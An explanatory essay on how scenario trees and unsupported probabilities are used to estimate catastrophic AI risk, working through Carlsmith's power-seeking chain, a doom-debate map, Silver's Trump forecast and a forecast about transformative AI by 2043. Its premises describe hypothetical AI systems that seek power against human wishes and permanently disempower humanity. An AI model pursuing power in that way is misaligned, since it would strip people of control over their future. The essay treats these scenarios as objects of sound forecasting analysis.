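# Do unsupported probabilities on AI scenario trees mislead more than they inform?

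## What is a scenario tree, and what do the numbers on it mean?

A scenario tree is a diagram that splits the future into branches and gives each a probability. People who study transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, use these trees to estimate how likely the technology is to lead to catastrophe. They break that question into smaller ones, assign a probability to each, and calculate the overall risk from those probabilities.

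P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the overall risk, meaning the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected some of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 20%. Hinton also said, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

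There is no data on how often civilisations survive building advanced AI, and nobody has a tested model of how the process goes. A figure like Hinton's is therefore an unsupported probability, a degree of belief based on neither frequency data nor a tested model. Critics call such numbers made up. The people who publish them mostly concede that they lack data, but think a rough number is better than a vague word. The dispute is over whether the numbers inform readers or mislead them.

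### Nodes, branches and conditional probability

A tree starts at a single point, the root. Each node represents a question, with one branch for each possible answer. The answers must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so the probabilities on the branches from any one node add up to 1. Each path ends at a leaf, which represents one complete course of events at the level of detail the author has chosen.

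Past the first node, every number on a branch is a conditional probability: the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The notation P(B|A) reads "the probability of B given A". To find the probability that both happen, multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

If the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%, and the chance that rain would stop the match is 50%, then the chance of a match stopped by rain is 15%. The 50% is conditional, meaning it applies only if it rains. The overall chance that the match is stopped, for any reason, might be about 16%. Confusing a conditional chance with an overall one is the most common mistake with scenario trees, and it is harder to notice when the subject is AI than when it is the weather.

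### The conjunctive chain

Some trees have only one path that matters. In a conjunctive chain the outcome needs every listed step to happen, so its probability is the product of the steps, each conditional on all the steps before it:

P(outcome) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The standard example in AI risk comes from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems that seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough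 to grasp what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

The argument has six premises. The short labels below come from the philosopher David Thorstad, who treats the argument as a leading formulation of the worry and argues against it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
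|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
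| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's six original probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, so the original numbers no longer reflect his view.

Carlsmith gives more support for some of his numbers than for others. He puts 20% against Incentives mainly because narrow, specialised systems might together do most of the work, leaving little need for a planning agent. He puts 35% against Power-Seeking because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. For Disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control. The 65% on Possibility draws on forecasting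 work that the report does not go into. Of the 95%, he admits, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

The words "given the premises above it" matter because the calculation needs conditional probabilities. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which suits a philosopher who wants to dispute whether they are true, but using unconditional probabilities in the calculation would give the wrong result. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage in this way only if the first three premises held. The unconditional probability of Power-Seeking would then be 13.5%, which is 65% multiplied by the probabilities of those three premises. Putting 13.5% into the chain instead of 65% would count those premises twice and give a final probability of about 1% instead of 5%.

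Someone who gives conditional probabilities also commits to what they should believe if the conditions come true. Suppose the first four premises came true and Carlsmith learned nothing else relevant. He should then put the chance of catastrophe at 40% × 95%, or 38%, by the figures in the table. A reader who already regards the first premise as settled can drop the 65% and will get about 8%. Chains are useful partly because a critic can replace one number and see how the result changes, which a bare "5%" doesn't allow.

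The product is the probability of one route to disaster, while P(doom) covers all of them. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". His calculation excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI for terrible ends.

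### The partition tree

A partition tree divides all futures into exclusive cases and averages the outcome's probability over them. With two cases, A and not-A, the formula is:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not-A) × P(E|not-A)

With more cases, the sum has one term for each. The result is the average danger across the cases, weighted by how likely each case is, so it must lie between the danger in the safest case and the danger in the worst.

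A recent example comes from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on research projects. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an interactive tree that a team under his lead built there in 2026. Users pick the event that worries them (an existential catastrophe, everyone's death, the release of a bioweapon) and a period, such as 30 years. The basic tree then branches at four points:

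- whether AI makes the event more likely or not;
- if it does, whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several;
- if from a single AI, whether that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing (a crude missile-warning system with control over retaliation would have none);
- if it has such a model, whether it expects the danger to come about, as in the classic story of a hostile superintelligence, or has made a mistake.

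Each split after the first divides one branch of the split before it, so the four splits produce five end cases. A full set of answers takes nine numbers, four for the splits and five for the probability of the event in each end case. In this invented example, a user thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely. If it does, the user thinks there is a 40% chance that a single AI is the main source. If a single AI is the main source, there is a 90% chance that it has an internal model, and if it has one, a 30% chance that it expects the catastrophe.

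| End case | Probability of the case | Probability of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not raise the danger | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Several AIs | 48% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Single AI, no internal model | 3.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Single AI, has a model, does not expect catastrophe | 20.2% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Single AI, has a model, expects catastrophe | 8.6% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 11.7% |

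The user supplies all nine numbers. The tool doesn't check them against data, and for most of them no data exists. A user who has no opinion on the finer splits can override them by entering a number higher up the tree, and one who is unsure can enter a range, such as 50% to 70%. Users can also load preset "worldviews", in which an AI has estimated prominent people's own guesses from their public statements. Those people have not endorsed the presets.

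The tool has a reset button that returns every value to 50%. A weighted average of 50%s is 50%, whatever the weights, so after a reset the map gives a 50% chance of doom. A chain of six steps like Carlsmith's, with 50% on each, gives 1.6%. Neither result contains any information about AI. The way an author splits an outcome can bias the estimate before anyone has thought about the subject.

The partition formula also holds for any set of cases that are exclusive and complete, whether or not they are useful. One could split the future by whether a certain coin lands heads, and the sum would still be right. Readers of Herrington's post made roughly this objection to the last two branching points. One found the question of whether a superintelligence has a model of catastrophe basically irrelevant, and thought the tree left out questions that seemed to matter more: how fast AI will advance once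 it nears human level, whether today's alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will take the danger seriously. Herrington replied that the word "AI" covers old-fashioned systems too, and that a structure meant for everybody will contain parts that mean nothing to some people. Drawing the tree did have a benefit that did not depend on any of the numbers. The team reports that it led them to take more seriously a kind of scenario they had hardly considered, in which a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI makes a mistake.

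A member of the same project came away with a more basic doubt. *Are we locked into P(doom)?* argues that many nodes on such trees are questions of definition presented as questions of fact, and that probabilities on them are "just intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure". Two people who mean different things by "dangerous AI" can give different percentages without disagreeing. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the headline figure. As Axios notes, some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Herrington's team also struggled to define what it means for AI to make a catastrophe more likely. However, the essay's remedy is another tree, which multiplies the probabilities of three claims: that dangerous conditions in the world can change, that AI can change them, and that they worsen faster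 than people can correct them. As written, the formula does not condition each probability on the earlier claims, so it is right only if the three are independent, and the first two do not seem to be.

### What a subjective probability is

The total follows arithmetically from the inputs, but the inputs themselves need interpreting. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief stated as a number between 0 and 1. It cannot be a frequency in any ordinary sense, because there will be only one 2070. In the twentieth century, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage each defined degrees of belief precisely, in terms of the choices a person would make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes their methods.

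De Finetti's definition of probability is the simplest. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If that price is 5 cents, her probability is 5%, or odds of 19 to 1 against.

A literal bet on doom works badly because the winner would not be around to collect. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not she would take the bet. Even then, she may have no single price. If she would buy the bet at 2 cents but sell it only at 15, one number misdescribes her opinion.

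Ramsey and Savage inferred probabilities from people's preferences between options, rather than from tickets. Suppose a woman values three outcomes at 100, 30 and 0, and is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a gamble that gives her the best one if X is true and the worst one if it is not. Ramsey's formula puts her degree of belief in X at (30 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 0.3. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. Ramsey also remarked that every decision is in a sense a bet. Carlsmith defends his exercise in a similar way, arguing that people's actions express bets about the future whether or not they write down a forecast. On this view, a minister who leaves AI unregulated is betting on what AI will do, even if she has never stated a probability.

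A person's degrees of belief should be coherent, which means they should obey the rules of probability. The classic argument for this is that an incoherent person will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she loses whatever happens. Suppose she gives 10% to human extinction from AI, 15% to a collapse of civilisation that people survive, and 20% to one or the other happening. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the last figure should be 25%. A trader buys a ticket from her for 20 cents that pays $1 if either outcome happens, and sells her a separate $1 ticket on each outcome, for 10 and 15 cents. If either outcome happens, the $1 she wins on one ticket covers the $1 she owes on another. If neither happens, nobody owes anything. In every case she loses 5 cents, because she paid 25 cents for her tickets and received 20 for the one she sold.

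On this view, a scenario tree is a tool for keeping one's probabilities coherent, since the rules of probability tie the total to the steps. Suppose someone multiplies the probabilities along her chain and gets 5%, but she had believed all along that the total was 20%. She now knows that her opinions are inconsistent, but Dutch book theorems don't settle whether she should raise the steps or lower the total. Forecasters often write as though the steps must be right and the gut feeling about the total must give way, but coherence alone is no reason to favor the steps.

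Coherence allows people to hold very different probabilities. Yampolskiy holds that doom is more than 99.99% likely, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun, by Herrington's account, puts extinction below 0.01%. Both can be coherent, meaning that no bookmaker could offer either of them a set of bets that they would consider fair but that would guarantee them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox form of this view "a permissive epistemology", because it lets a person assign probability 1 to a plain absurdity so long as her other opinions fit. Many statisticians and philosophers find this unacceptable. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and Galavotti's observation that people in many fields, including physicists and forensic scientists, suspect subjectivism of meaning that anything goes. So someone who calls the numbers on her tree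 "just subjective probabilities" has told readers what kind of numbers they are, but has given them no reason to adopt them.

### Calibration and scoring rules

Ramsey suggested connecting degrees of belief to the world by looking at habits. If someone has a habit of concluding that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, Ramsey thought his confidence should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is now called calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

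Calibration by itself is a weak test. A forecaster who answers 50% to each of ten questions, five of which turn out true, is perfectly calibrated, but his answers don't help anyone tell the true ones from the false ones. Another forecaster who answers 80% on each of the true ones and 20% on each of the false ones is badly calibrated, since the events she called 80% likely happened every time, yet her answers are better on every question. The philosopher James Joyce raised an objection of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. A good forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

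A scoring rule combines these virtues into one number by comparing each forecast with what happened. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect her best score only by stating what she believes. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the gap between her probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 10% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 1% raises it to about 0.098, and saying 30% raises it to 0.13. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.18 for saying 10% but only 0.10 for saying 0%, so the rule would reward her for denying a risk she believes in. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how Savage later made proper scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

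All of this assumes that there are several events and that somebody can observe how they turn out. Extinction, the root of a doom tree, can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Some inner nodes are easier to check, since people could in principle see whether AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. But Carlsmith concedes that he did not word his premises precisely enough for a prediction market to settle them.

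### Three complaints inside "made up"

People who call these numbers made up may mean that they are biased, too precise, or without any basis. A number can have one of these faults without the others. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, but its readings have a sound basis. An unbiased bathroom scale that displays milligrams gives readings that are too precise. A weight drawn out of a hat has no basis, no matter how much you round it.

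Critics who say a number lacks a basis are objecting to the evidence for it. Axios, for example, says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. On this view, someone who writes "5%" could as easily have written 1% or 30%, because nothing they know rules those numbers out. Some critics say such numbers have no basis at all. Others would say that the arguments Carlsmith gives for each premise provide some basis but constrain the answer only loosely.

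A critic who instead calls the method biased is claiming that it errs in a predictable direction, and should be able to name that direction. Carlsmith identifies two possible biases in his own estimates, which work in opposite directions. People may hesitate to put a very high probability on any single premise, so multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the product too low. His friends and colleagues are also, in his words, "*heavily* selected" for being worried about AI, which may push his estimates up. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so we can't assume they cancel.

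False precision is stating a number in a way that implies more knowledge than its author has. Carlsmith's six round figures multiply to 5.1376%, but he reports "~5%". He adds that plausible low and high inputs move the result between about 1% and about 40%, and that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations most on his mind. Robins (2025) gives three significant digits in the title *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, but disclaims any confidence that the answer is right and presents the figure as a way of laying out the essay's reasoning. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* argues that any percentage is too exact for an intuition, and that the graded phrases of American courts, such as "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", are better. That seems too strong, because someone can give a percentage and still claim very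 little, as in "Somewhere around 5%, but I could be talked into 1% or 20%".

These complaints are worth separating because they have different remedies. Rounding fixes false precision but doesn't supply a missing basis, so "about 5%" is no better founded than 5.1376%. A known bias can be corrected for. A missing basis requires evidence or a model that has passed some test. Without either, the honest options are to treat the number as very tentative or to leave it out.

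### What it would mean to mislead more than inform

A number can have all three faults and still help its reader. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways in which a weather forecast can be good: consistency, the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks; quality, the match between forecasts and the weather that follows; and value, the benefit people gain by using the forecast to make decisions. Hinton's 10% to 20% may well be consistent, if it honestly reports his gut feeling, but its quality can't be checked. Value ultimately matters most to someone who has to act.

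Suppose a foundation director is deciding whether to fund research on AI safety, and she reads in a report that the risk is 5%. If a more careful look at the same evidence would have led her to 10%, but she would fund the research at either figure, the error does her no harm. But if she treats the 5% like a measured accident rate, considers the matter closed, and cancels an inquiry that would have changed her mind, the number has misled her, even if nobody could ever show that it was wrong.

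The usefulness of an unsupported probability also depends on what the director would have had instead. Carlsmith defends his percentages by arguing that they communicate better than phrases like "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 30%. It is easier for an unsupported probability to improve on such a phrase, or on the director's own unexamined hunch, than on a plain list of the ways things could go wrong, with the arguments for each and no numbers.

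So the charge that these numbers mislead more than they inform is a claim about decisions. It is true if the total harm from the decisions the numbers make worse exceeds the total gain from the decisions they improve, compared with what the same people would have decided without them.

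## Does splitting an outcome into steps make the estimate better or worse?

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver published *Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, an article listing six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. Silver reported 2%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

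One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Silver's estimates for the later stages can also be compared with prediction markets. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets implied about 74%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered the episode a clear case of the "multiple-stage fallacy", his name for making an outcome look improbable by listing many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. He says this happens because people don't adjust each probability enough for the earlier steps having happened, overlook other routes to the outcome, and are reluctant to state extreme probabilities.

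Silver's 2% for Trump was an unsupported probability. In *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Morris (2016) recounts Silver's admission that his site had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a formal model. There was too little data for one because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972. Multiplying six steps of 50% each would give any candidate a 1.6% chance, whereas a tree that divided the possibilities into separate cases, with a 50% chance of Trump winning in each, would have given him 50%.

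### Weak conditioning

Each probability in a chain should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages by picturing the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade, instead of a Trump who had just beaten everyone in the early states.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is much stronger than he looks. If he is, he has a 95% chance of passing any given stage, and if he isn't, he has a 45% chance. Taken alone, each stage has a pass rate of exactly 50%, because 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%. But each stage he passes is evidence that he is stronger than he looks.

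| Stage | Probability that he is strong, given the stages passed so far | Probability of passing this stage | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 55% | 27% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% | 17% |
| 4 | 51% | 71% | 12% |
| 5 | 69% | 79% | 9% |
| 6 | 82% | 86% | 8% |

His chance of passing all six stages is correctly 8%, five times the result of multiplying six 50% chances. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the remaining two is 68%, not far from the markets' estimate for the real Trump. So a forecaster could judge every stage correctly on its own and still be badly wrong about the chance of passing all six.

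Silver later thought that his starting figure should have been 10% to 12%, a claim the election analyst Sam Wang discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). An average of 70% per stage would have produced 12%. The seemingly modest increase from 50% to 70% at each stage multiplies the result by more than seven.

A forecaster can know the rule and still get the estimate wrong. Yudkowsky points out that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. To estimate the fifth step in a chain, a forecaster has to work out what would have made the first four turn out as assumed, then revise all their other beliefs to match.

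### Missing routes and timid numbers

An author who treats a chain's product as the total gets too low a figure if other routes to the outcome exist. Yudkowsky doesn't think this hurt Silver much, since a candidate has to win delegates one way or another. It matters more for AI. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI with five steps:

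- people build artificial superintelligence (90%);
- ordinary training fails to align it (30%);
- better alignment methods fail too (30%);
- nobody shuts it down after a near miss (40%);
- it is able to defeat humanity (80%).

These probabilities multiply to 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the estimate has all three of the problems Yudkowsky identified. The chain leaves out a world where most AIs are aligned but a single rogue one seizes power, and a world where people gradually lose influence without a takeover. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, though Bentham's Bulldog gave that a separate 8%.

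Bentham's Bulldog says that he conditioned each step on the ones before, and his wording supports this. It is harder to tell whether he conditioned enough. If ordinary training fails to align a superintelligence, alignment is harder than he expected, so he should also be less hopeful about the better methods. Raising the third figure from 30% to 50% and the fourth from 40% to 60% would take the total from 2.6% to 6.5%, but he can't determine from the arithmetic whether to make those changes.

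Timidity about assigning high probabilities distorts the estimate even when the author has the structure right. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and even at 95% each they multiply to only 60%. To conclude that a ten-step outcome is 90% likely, an author must give each step about 99%, and few people will do that for ten claims about the future, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Longer lists therefore tend to produce lower estimates, and an author who wants a low estimate can always add another step.

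An author who prefers one outcome may not notice the temptation. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) accuses Silver's site of motivated reasoning, saying that its writers disliked Trump and gave up the six-stages theory slowly and grudgingly, even though they had polls that showed him in the lead.

Timidity can also make danger look larger. Harms imagines splitting survival into years. A person might say that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, given that it survived the year before. That estimate looks cautious, but over a hundred years it multiplies to a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of extinction. The bias lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the author puts at the end of the chain, so an author who thinks survival is the outcome with many requirements can use it to frighten people.

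### In defence of the chain

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities can't itself be a fallacy. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" obscures this, because it could mean either that breaking an event into stages is a mistake or that people make particular mistakes when they do it. A critic who only uses the name hasn't shown which mistake occurred. Carlsmith makes the related point, about his own six premises, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true.

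People do overlook requirements when nobody lists them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a fictional woman who had been a student activist. About 85% of respondents rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professionals make the same mistake, which is called the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension was. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. A vivid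 sequence of events can seem more likely than any one of its parts, and writing a probability on each step is a good way to guard against this error.

Both errors are real, but they bias estimates in opposite directions and are unlikely to cancel out. A detailed story about AI takeover probably sounds too likely when told without numbers, and probably comes out too unlikely when split into ten steps with a probability on each.

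The programmer Jeff Kaufman gives the fullest defence of the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote said, and that he left out alternative routes because he had considered them and found them far less likely than the main one. He says he wasn't looking for reasons to say no, because he set a threshold before he built the model and would have signed up if the result had cleared it. He concedes that his first version had so many categories of "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later fixed. He also agrees that fully imagining the earlier steps is hard, and that this is a reason to trust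 such estimates less.

Kaufman then observes that businesses use chains all the time. To predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, a company estimates what share will click, what share of those will open an account, and what share of those will pay. He says these conversion funnels do much better than guessing the overall rate.

That is good evidence for the arithmetic, but a company can count what happens at each step. It counts only the people who got that far, so each measured rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. The rate at the payment page, for example, reflects the fact that the customers who reach it are the keen ones. Someone building a doom tree has to imagine how passing the earlier steps changes the probability of the next one.

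Good forecasters also use chains without such records. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting tournaments, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. An AI forecaster described in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used the same reasoning when it put a 7% chance on American respiratory infections halving by 2040, citing a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements". These examples show that forecasters with good records find the method useful, but not how well it works on questions where they have no record.

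### What happened when other people filled in Carlsmith's chain

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, asked a group of them to put probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform, and could revise their answers one last time in May 2023. Carlsmith had also collected written reviews from philosophers and AI researchers, nine of whom gave a probability for every premise. The table uses the same short labels as before and shows each group's median, or middle answer.

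| Premise (each given the ones above it) | Superforecasters | Nine reviewers | Reviewers' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 65% | 25% to 90% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 20% to 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 65% | 0.1% to 80% |
| Power-Seeking | 25% | 63% | 10% to 90% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 50% | 0.5% to 95% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 90% | 50% to 98% |
| Product of the medians | 0.2% | 9.6% | |
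| Median overall estimate | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% to 65% |

The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, five times higher. The gap could be read as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying the steps gave too low a probability and the overall estimate corrected it.

However, taking medians could produce the gap even if each forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ann gives the two steps in a chain probabilities of 80% and 20%, Bob gives them 20% and 80%, and Carol gives them 30% and 30%. Their overall probabilities are 16%, 16% and 9%, so the median is 16%. But the median for each step is 30%, and multiplying those medians gives 9%. If Carol changes her answers to 50% and 50%, the gap reverses, because the step medians now multiply to 25% while the median overall probability is still 16%.

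This happened with Carlsmith's reviewers. The product of their median estimates for each step is nearly three times the median of their overall estimates, a gap in the opposite direction from the superforecasters'. Since aggregation alone produced a factor of three here, the superforecasters' factor of five is not surprising. Aggregation could explain all of it or could be hiding a real inconsistency.

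A better test compares each reviewer's overall estimate with the product of their own step estimates. The two match for eight of the nine reviewers, give or take rounding, probably because they multiplied the steps to get the total. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His steps multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and named the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his worries about the report. He trusted his view of the whole more than the product. The Dutch book argument implies that he was entitled to do this, but that he should then have revised at least one of his step estimates.

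The wording of the question also affects the estimate. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that advanced systems capable of seeking power would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) by the same year. The definitions differ, so the two figures can be consistent, though the gap is wide for a difference in definition. They gave a 6% chance that general AI, if it arrived by 2070, would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises. The later deadline explains some of that difference, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would still misjudge what the group believed.

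The chain was more useful for locating disagreement. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that dangerous systems will be possible, wanted and hard to align, against his 21%. But if those premises hold, their figures give a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and his give 25%. So they would gain little from arguing with him about whether alignment is hard, and more from arguing about whether people could recover from a serious AI accident. Disagreement about whether permanent loss of power to AI would be a catastrophe is different, because that is largely an ethical question on which forecasting skill gives nobody special authority.

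Splitting the question into steps didn't bring the reviewers' estimates together. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, mostly because he put 0.1% on Alignment Difficulty and 0.5% on Disempowerment. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, did not use all six premises and put his total above 77%. Both read the same report, yet their totals differ by a factor of nearly four million. Even without Thorstad, the reviewers' estimates in the table for Disempowerment alone range from 20% to 95%.

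### Ten steps to 0.4%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the method at greater length. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won several forecasting prizes. They wrote the paper for a contest on the likelihood that, by 2043, AI would do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They took human cost to be $25 an hour.

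| Step, by 2043 and given the steps above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running a human-equivalent AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
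| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

They explain most of these carefully. The 16%, for instance, combines two distributions. One covers how much computation a human-level AI needs, from less than a hundred-thousandth to more than a hundred thousand times their estimate of what a human brain performs. The other covers how much cheaper computation will get. They estimated that a human-level AI on 2023 hardware might cost about $1 million an hour, so the price had to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000. The 70% for war relies on forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

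They also ask whether their framework is a trick, and they concede that any product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover the alternative routes and that they conditioned the probabilities properly. For example, they raised the risk of war and regulation because a world close to such AI would be more frightened. To show that the framework can produce a high number, they run it for 2100 and get 41%.

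The 2100 result shows that the framework can produce high totals, but it doesn't show that the steps for 2043 are properly conditioned on one another, and the paper is open to criticism on this point. It assumes that if this kind of AI arrives by 2043, it will arrive near the end of the period, after nearly twenty years in which a war or a pandemic could intervene. It recommends that readers who expect it within five or ten years cut the risks of derailment substantially. But success in the early steps is evidence of fast progress. If the algorithms, the quick learning and the low costs have all been achieved, it is more likely that they were achieved early, and the estimates for the later steps should take that into account.

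Events up to late 2026 bear mainly on the first three steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% for algorithms partly on the failure of self-driving cars, which they thought might still not match human drivers in cost and quality by 2043. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, so the unusual situations that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stressed still cause failures.

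The step on fast learning rested on the idea that an AI might need decades of real-world practice to learn a skilled job, as people do. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they learned to do so without decades of practice. Software is an easy case because a computer can test code cheaply, and a chef's or a nurse's work may still be slow to learn. The same agents also cast doubt on the cost estimate. They don't match people at every task, but they do skilled work for far less than $1 million an hour, which suggests that useful intelligence needs much less computation than a simulated brain.

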